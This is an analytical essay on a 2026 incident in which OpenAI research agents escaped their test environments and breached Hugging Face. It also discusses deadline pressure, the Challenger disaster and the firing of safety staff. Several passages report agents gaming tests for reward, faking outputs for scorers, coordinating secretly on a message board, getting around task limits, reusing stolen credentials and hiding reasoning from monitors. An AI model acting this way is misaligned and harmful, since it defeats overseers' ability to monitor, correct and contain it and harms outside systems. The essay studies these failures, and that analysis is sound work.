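OpenAI trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score across many tasks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received a high score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of its environment, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of behavior had become more common as the run went on.

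OpenAI did not mean to teach this. The company says that at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended, and that it tries to fix those that can't. It deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work. On an impossible task, persistence led agents to try increasingly doubtful methods. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board.

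Containment and alignment also affected each other. The research model was in training during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. When responders rebuilt the package service, they removed the messages but left the model unchanged, and its agents had a new board running within two days of the rebuild.

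### Monitoring

The company's network security tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. The company also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack took place.

The tests also lacked the guardrails that OpenAI puts around its products, which include filters against dangerous hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI says these guardrails would have caught the behavior. In experiments after the incident, the product version's instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in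 each record the company tried it on. OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitors it runs today would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That test is probably too favorable. OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. An extra day's warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On June 27 staff had two weeks' warning and let the test run.

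OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some guardrails, because a filter that blocks hacking would have blocked the assigned tasks and made the test useless. But the test did not require leaving the models unmonitored, since a monitor that only alerts people has no effect on a model's score. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

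The agents' attempts to fool the scorer also threatened monitoring. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained outputs that agents had faked. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and the preparations remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from those transcripts. If they use the same one, more ambitious faking could have weakened monitoring as well.

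### Containment

OpenAI kept the agents off the internet but connected them all to a service that was on it. The service did not keep users' activity separate, so agents in sandboxes that looked isolated could communicate through it. The shared login was a standing privilege, meaning that agents had it by default, whether or not a task required it. Withdrawing it in July did not solve the problem, because the minimal permissions agents needed to install software also let them leave messages.

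The agents then got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI could not have patched these in advance, and without them the attack could hardly have happened as it did. But a security team can assume that widely used software has unknown flaws, even if no one can predict a particular one. How much damage a flaw does depends on what the software connects to, which OpenAI had decided. Some of what followed was less surprising. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's network exploited an operating-system flaw that was already public, and agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the package service.

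### Response

The August 26 technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary OpenAI posted the same day uses "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signals. A later New York Times report, which Marcus quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), adds that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of tests months before the break-in.

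OpenAI did not say why the May sighting went no further, and in August it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signs. Its partial explanation, which is plausible, was that the agents' behavior did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. The events of early July looked like a compromised server to a security engineer, and the responders handled that problem competently. An alignment specialist might have asked why agents in separate tests were helping one another and whether they would do it again after the repair.

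How staff respond to a warning affects every layer. News of the sighting in May did not reach people with authority over both training and security, so they never had to decide what to do about it. If they had known, they could have stopped rewarding the behavior, put monitors on the tests and cut the agents off from the package service, though they might have done none of this.

### Which causes weakened more than one layer

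The table sorts the main causes by the layers they weakened. The sorting is a matter of judgment. "Indirectly" means a cause put more strain on a layer without creating a gap in it.

| Cause | Alignment | Monitoring | Containment | Organizational choice or technical surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | Yes | No | Indirectly | Some of each |
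| Impossible tasks, with very large allowances for reasoning | Yes | No | Indirectly | Mostly choice |
| Product guardrails switched off for testing | Yes | Yes | No | Choice |
| Reasoning monitors not run on these tests | No | Yes | No | Choice |
| One package service and login for many agents | Indirectly | No | Yes | Choice |
| Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory | No | No | Yes | Surprise |
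| Cooperation between agents in separate tests | Yes | No | Yes | Surprise, until staff saw it in May |
| Warnings in May and June that did not stop the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Choice |

The unknown software flaws, the clearest technical surprise, weakened only containment, while three other causes directly weakened more than one layer. Two of these were organizational. The third was cooperation between agents, which some people at OpenAI already knew about by the time of the attack. We can't tell from one incident how often such causes operate, and an account written by the company involved may leave some out.

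The incident is a real example of the covariance described earlier, because internal testing left alignment and monitoring weak when containment was under the most strain. Anyone who judged OpenAI's safeguards by how they performed around its products would have badly underestimated the chance that they would fail together in its research environment.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, and may not reach the internet directly or through another service. Reasoning monitors must cover all training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company is also expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and setting thresholds of bad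 behavior at which staff must step in during a training run.

Each of these measures deals with a single layer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Only one change, a new procedure for misbehaving models, applies to all three layers. It will define what staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it.

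OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would have made a difference if it had applied to security alerts at the time. The June 27 alert was genuine, and the responders knew it, so the rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the attack. On July 19, agents began reading the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, well past the 30-minute limit. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the staff on duty in June evidently did not think theirs was that severe.

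### Human decisions and the agents' own choices

In OpenAI's view, alignment and security both failed. It describes the agents' conduct as misaligned and blames an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. It also accepts that its controls, monitoring coverage and handling of warnings fell short.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made an incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, is more concerned that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorized. A test at Britain's AI Security Institute prompted both to comment on a series of incidents. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents running on Anthropic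 and OpenAI models took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise.

How well Mitchell's remark fits the Hugging Face case depends on what OpenAI asked the agents to do. The company did not publish the prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but Wijk and colleagues report that it told each agent to use one specified weakness in one target program and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed that limit at length and then worked to get around it. OpenAI had therefore asked the agents to hack, but not to break into Hugging Face.

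Hobbhahn's reading has to account for the hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured under its product version's instructions and software. If the agents' choices depend so heavily on conditions that people set, those people had much control over the outcome. But applied very roughly to the 700 attackers, a hundredfold drop would still leave seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others then used.

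The evidence favors Mitchell on the narrower question of why several layers failed together. People, not the agents, switched off the guardrails, left the tests without reasoning monitors and let the June alert pass. Hobbhahn's best evidence is that similar behavior has appeared in models from several developers, which makes it hard to blame on one company's training. The lack of monitoring is also hard to blame on one company. Martin sees it as the common failure in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, so OpenAI's managers were probably not alone in thinking that an internal test did not need watching.

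## How release deadlines and rivalry weaken testing and security together

A team may leave an internal test unwatched because setting up the monitoring takes time. Production pressure is pressure to meet deadlines that diverts time, money or authority from safety work. In an AI company, much of it comes from release dates, which depend partly on what rivals are doing.

### From a fixed date to weaker layers

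Managers may set a model's release date for reasons unrelated to its safety, such as a conference or a rival's launch. Full testing has to wait until training is finished, so if training overruns and the date doesn't move, the whole delay is taken out of testing time. For example, if a company allows ten weeks for training and two for testing, a 10% overrun in training cuts testing time in half.

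Halving the time for testing can more than quadruple the chance of missing a harmful behavior. If a model shows the behavior once in 1,000 test runs on average, a team with time for 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of never seeing it. With time for only 1,500 runs, that chance rises to 22%. A team that does see the behavior still has to find the cause, fix it and test again, which is hard to do in the last two days before a launch.

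Under deadline pressure, managers can easily put off security work, such as building a stronger sandbox, month after month, because customers wouldn't see the improvement and each delay usually has no visible result. The engineers who would do the work may also be needed for the launch.

By then, launching on time has become the default, and anyone who wants to wait must show that the model is dangerous. The evidence would have to come from the tests that the schedule cut short. A team that ran out of time may have nothing alarming to report, which managers can easily take as a sign that the model is safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with "High" capability before release, but it requires them during development only if the model reaches the top level, "Critical". For most models, then, the main decision about safeguards comes just before release, when the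 pressure to keep the date is greatest.

A single release deadline can weaken all three layers. Alignment testers get fewer runs, the monitoring team has to cover a new model before the team is ready, and the security team postpones repairs. If a security review misses a flaw as often as the alignment test above misses a behavior, halving the time for both raises the chance that both miss from about 0.25% to 5%.

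Haste is also dangerous long before release, most of all when a company tests a model with reduced safeguards, because that testing relies on containment and monitoring being ready. Deadlines encourage companies to test too little, which can let a bad model reach customers, and to test too soon, which can put a dangerous model in a poorly secured environment.

### What employees told OpenAI's executives

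The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes what looks like a case of testing too soon. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives that tests were poorly monitored. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. As reported, they did not claim that the monitoring was good enough.

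The employees say the company took no extra precautions as a result, according to a longer Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). They also say staff kept raising concerns for months, and the company ignored the concerns or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it was improving its security practices, recognized that it had to move faster, and had slowed some of its development.

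The two employees are anonymous, but the newspaper's reporters saw their emails, so the warning is well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterward rests on the employees' word. It is uncertain whether acting on the emails would have prevented the break-in, although the gap they described was much like the one OpenAI later acknowledged.

OpenAI staff raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. The sources said some staff came away convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details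 of many projects unrelated to their own work. Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar argument under his own name, writing that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Elana Widmann, another OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company is among the most targeted in the world, invests heavily in security, and has recently shown that its program works. OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly restricted repositories, and that its main repository does not contain the numerical weights that determine how its models behave. This reduces the exposure that employees described, but it doesn't show whether leaders put speed first. The five sources can't establish that either, because they know what they told managers but can only infer what managers cared about.

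Rapid growth could have produced some of the same gaps without any deadline. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect of a research lab that had grown very quickly and focused on beating competitors. But a staffing decision from August suggests that priorities also mattered. According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that is right, OpenAI already employed people who could do this work and had assigned them to something else.

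### Shorter tests, and evidence from other developers

News reports have described OpenAI allowing too little time for safety testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o, launched that May, into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

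OpenAI responded in 2025 that automation had made its tests faster. This is a fair point, because a company with enough computing power can do 3,000 runs in an afternoon, so calendar days are a poor measure of how much testing took place. But automation helps less when people have to notice something they had not thought to test for and find out what it means. If GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some capabilities, a test lasting a few days would probably miss similar ones.

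The evidence about other developers is thinner, and much of it concerns documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of tests and risks, several weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Both companies may have finished their tests on time, but outsiders had no model card to check this against at launch.

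凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents in which their models attacked other computer systems during tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, called OpenAI's safety measures especially bad but said other companies were not much better. In Anthropic's case, the models accidentally had internet access during a phase of testing that should have had none, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Such a mistake can happen at a company with no deadlines, so it is weak evidence of production pressure.

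### Why a developer hesitates to slow down alone

The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B. Each can wait until its safety work is done or rush to release. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by waiting and 4 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore rush and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had waited.

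The result depends on L, the average loss a developer suffers from its own accidents when it rushes, through lawsuits, lost customers or forced pauses. Rushing yields 8 − L against a rival that waits and 4 − L against one that rushes. If L is less than 2, rushing is still better in both cases. If L is more than 3, waiting is better in both. Between 2 and 3, a developer does best by copying its rival, so both will wait only if each trusts the other to wait.

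L includes only the harm that the developer pays for. Suppose rushing causes 10 units of harm on average. A developer that bears 15% of that harm has an L of 1.5 and rushes. At 25% it will wait if its rival waits, and at 35% it will wait even if its rival rushes. Liability law can therefore slow a race without an agreement between developers. The table simplifies a great deal, because real developers choose repeatedly and can see a rival's releases far more easily than its safety work.

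*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, and said that agreement might be hard to reach. The next day, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that both chief executives wanted a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, which removes one source of pressure. But agreements between competitors carry legal risks, and Altman's support for a slowdown has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*. Rules that bind every developer would remove the need for rivals to trust each other, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national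 safety requirements based on what a model can do.

Several developers' safety policies have depended partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted them. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could in principle put Meta's model below the threshold.

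The argument for such clauses is that withholding a dangerous capability protects few people once anyone can get it elsewhere. This makes some sense for misuse by customers but much less for containment, because a rival's weak sandbox does not reduce the damage if a company's own agents get out. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's also limits how far two companies could weaken their safeguards in response to each other, provided that each can judge the other's correctly.

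In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were racing ahead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called for a global pause in June. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to pause only when others do.

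### When OpenAI's schedule gave way

Deadlines do not always win. OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times between July and September 2026.

| OpenAI's decision | What prompted it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access (July) | Hugging Face break-in | After |
| Slowed the release of a new model, Astra (August 7) | Tests suggesting a "Critical" level of hacking ability | Before any known harm from Astra |
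| Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run (announced August 18) | The break-in and the Astra results | After the break-in |
| Paused training and testing of its most capable models (September 20 to October 1) | A research model got out of its restricted environment | After a containment failure |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Researchers' safety concerns | Before release |

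OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, rather than waiting, as is usual, to establish that it had. The same week, members of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was slowing tests while it upgraded its security. Months earlier, executives had told the two employees roughly the opposite. The delay was short, since Astra was available to customers by September 11.

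The August training pause also did not change the nearest release dates. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He added, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Holding back the largest planned run was probably a greater sacrifice than delaying the nearest releases would have been, because it delayed the company's next capability gains with no announced end date.

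The September failure was more worrying, although it did less harm. The research model used its access to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours, well past the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts. TechSpot reports that the company also decided not to resume training that model and to start again with better alignment methods. Work on other models restarted after OpenAI added two independent barriers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

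OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that tests can stop a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want something new to show. AI executives were also due at the White House the day after the announcement, with the industry under pressure over the recent incidents. Releasing a model with known problems that week would have been unusually damaging, so the decision may not show what OpenAI would do in a quieter month. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

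Monitoring is a continuing cost for OpenAI, which says it will not bill customers for the roughly 20% that monitoring adds to the computing it covers. The company has not said how much of its computing it monitors, so the total is unknown. If it monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, monitoring would add 10% to that computing. OpenAI could otherwise sell the extra capacity. Siddiqui reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Investigating the break-in was cheap by comparison. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that it took $4 million to $15 million of computing.

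All of these decisions came after the break-in in July. They show that OpenAI could change its schedule once a serious accident had raised the loss from carrying on (L in the payoff model). They are much weaker evidence about a company that has not yet had such an accident. In two of the decisions, OpenAI did act on test results before the model in question had harmed anyone, as testing is meant to allow.

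OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would apply even without a recent accident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. People who want to proceed would then have to make the case for safety, and a rushed team with little evidence would have a reason to stop. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it has yet to reach. The rule would help less if the managers who set the release date also decided whether the documents were good enough.

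### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in which it argued that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards in the report. Anthropic said its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might make a pause necessary.

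A pause makes a model safer only if the company uses the time for safety work. OpenAI used its two-week pause to strengthen security and monitoring. A developer that had already done that work would have less reason to pause, so a company that pauses may just have been further behind on it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised the pause but said that what matters is having enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a delay of any particular length.

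Anthropic's argument is weakest where it depends on staff following the safeguards. Production pressure makes people skip steps they would normally take, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its models had also recently had internet access that its own test plan ruled out, so one of its written plans had already failed in practice. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long the companies' efforts last and how robust they are will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from the inside. To test Anthropic's argument, an evaluator would need records of whether staff applied the safeguards in the last weeks before a release.

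## Why warnings from staff fail to change decisions

A written safeguard protects people only if managers act when staff tell them it isn't working. The OpenAI executives who put the testing schedule first had at least read the two employees' emails. Other warnings never reach anyone who could act on them, and the managers who hold them back may believe there is little to worry about. NASA's loss of the space shuttle Challenger is one of the best-documented cases.

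### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals, or O-rings, failed in the cold. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch those seals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure instead of closing.

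Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1978 he wrote a memo warning that leaks could cause a catastrophic failure, and his branch head signed it and sent it to senior managers. They sent a second memo a year later, but the commission found no reply to either.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring, the worst damage ever found on a primary seal in that type of joint. The shuttle came back safely, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. As more flights returned with damaged seals, NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In July 1985, after a primary seal failed in flight, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then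 waived it six times in a row.

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed the recommendation, although its engineers still objected.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalization of deviance" to the process by which people come to accept breaches of a safety norm because no disaster has followed. Hardly anyone at NASA had to break a rule for this to happen. The Presidential Commission found that, in a procedural sense, NASA had followed its launch review as written.

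According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argued that new managers in the same organization would probably have made the same decision, so replacing the managers would not have fixed the problem. She rejected the common view that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her argument. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* recounts that by then NASA had come to treat foam hitting the shuttle during launch as normal, just as it had once treated O-ring damage.

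### Structural secrecy and false assurance

Vaughan also described structural secrecy, the way division of labor and hierarchy keep safety information from those who decide, even when nobody is hiding it. NASA's launch review had four levels, starting with contractors who certified their own parts and ending with a senior official at headquarters. Neither that official nor the program manager one level below him knew about the launch constraint or the six waivers.

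Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings, but the commission found no mention of them in the reviews for that launch. The evening before the launch, Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at Marshall, heard Thiokol's concerns and decided against his deputy's recommendation to pass them up to the program manager. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts.

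A run of successful flights made the silence easier to accept. Engineers packed the joint with heat-resistant putty, and because their fixes seemed to work, NASA came to see the risk as acceptable, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But a short record of success is weak evidence of safety. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. Even if each flight had a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 29% of the time.

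The record also came from different conditions. The forecast for launch time was around 26°F, far colder than any flight the engineers had data on. An AI developer has a similar problem with each new model, because its good record comes from earlier models with different abilities.

### Applying Challenger to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) argues that AI companies now operate under four conditions that preceded the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening outside oversight. It also argues that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift toward disaster.

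They see false assurance when developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the model and the tests are sound. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. They see structural secrecy in the separation between safety teams, product teams and leaders, who have different information and incentives. Staff who look for dangerous behavior may document what they find but have no authority to change the outcome. Much of the evidence for this comes from researchers who resigned and criticized their employers in public. These researchers know the companies well, but staff whose managers listened had less reason to leave, so their experiences may be underrepresented.

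The cases also limit the argument, as in Paté-Cornell's study of Piper Alpha, because they leave out organizations whose standards slipped without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common, most of it probably does not end in disaster, since most flights and reactors operate safely.

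AI companies also differ from NASA in ways that make the comparison harder to apply. Engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning sign. On the other hand, AI companies employ many people who study and write about these dangers. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same. The Challenger case supports them, since Ray understood the danger eight years before the accident.

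One proposed test for telling drift from ordinary learning is to look at what prompts a company to change its safety policies. A company that is learning would change them when it discovers something new about safety, while a drifting company would loosen them in response to competitors. By that test, the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are mixed. Anthropic's chief science officer cited competitors when the company weakened its commitment to pause, which fits drift. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra test results. Axios notes that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The rewrite fits learning, provided that the new version is stricter.

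### How far a warning gets

A warning changes a decision only if someone notices a problem and reports it, others believe the report, it reaches a person with authority, and that person acts. If each of these five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the rest, only about a third of problems lead to any change.

A problem can go unnoticed because nobody is watching, as in the Hugging Face tests, or because the model conceals it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to sources who spoke to Axios, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. When this happens, monitoring has failed, and alignment stays weak because developers can't correct behavior they haven't seen.

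People who notice a problem may not report it. The operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small anomalies informally, because treating each one as a crisis would have been unmanageable. An AI researcher may also fear losing her job, or not know whether the rules let her discuss what she saw. If she keeps quiet about a model that cheats on its tests, the alignment team won't retrain it and the security team will have no reason to strengthen the model's sandbox.

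People may also not believe a report. Thiokol kept questioning the joint measurements for years, even after two further tests showed more movement than its engineers had predicted. Warnings about alignment are especially easy to doubt because evidence such as a few strange transcripts may have an innocent explanation, whereas a security engineer can prove that a network route is open by using it. Managers may therefore fix containment and leave alignment weak, much as OpenAI's responders repaired the package service in July without changing the model.

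A credible report can still fail to reach anyone with authority over all three layers, as seems to have happened with the May sighting of OpenAI's agents on their message board. When that happens, all three layers stay weak.

Even when a warning reaches a manager who believes it, the manager may decide that the company would lose too much by acting on it. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that concern among employees there increased with seniority. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, better reporting channels would not help much, since the people at the top already know about the risks.

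Warnings about different layers usually come from different specialists but go to the same few executives. An executive who is too busy to read them, or unwilling to delay a release, can therefore leave several layers weak at once. A second reporting route, such as a direct line to the board, helps if it leads to someone else with the power to act. If every route leads to the same executive, who acts on 80% of credible warnings, adding routes cannot raise the share acted on above 80%.

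### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not say what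 they were or connect them with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said the company had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. It also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

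Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and executives and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three employees for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They denied leaking a story about monitoring problems with Astra.

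Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the alleged violations were. An AI company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and doing safety work does not exempt anyone from the rules. But the letter points out that OpenAI was still developing its policies for working with outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation. Someone could have followed normal practice in August and still have broken a rule as the company interpreted it in late September.

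The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI was justified. Staff who don't know which conduct led to a dismissal may avoid anything that resembles it, including contact with outside evaluators. The three say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up, which is plausible, but their letter includes no estimate of how many. Between them, the three had worked on alignment tests, monitoring models' reasoning and investigating a containment failure, so colleagues in all these areas had reason to notice the dismissals.

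An earlier dispute over a security warning was similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired by 2024, said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. He said the company later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts this but gives only Aschenbrenner's side.

### Staff fears in November 2026

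Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, Mills reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

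OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It also disputed the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company. The Hugging Face attack supports that objection, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

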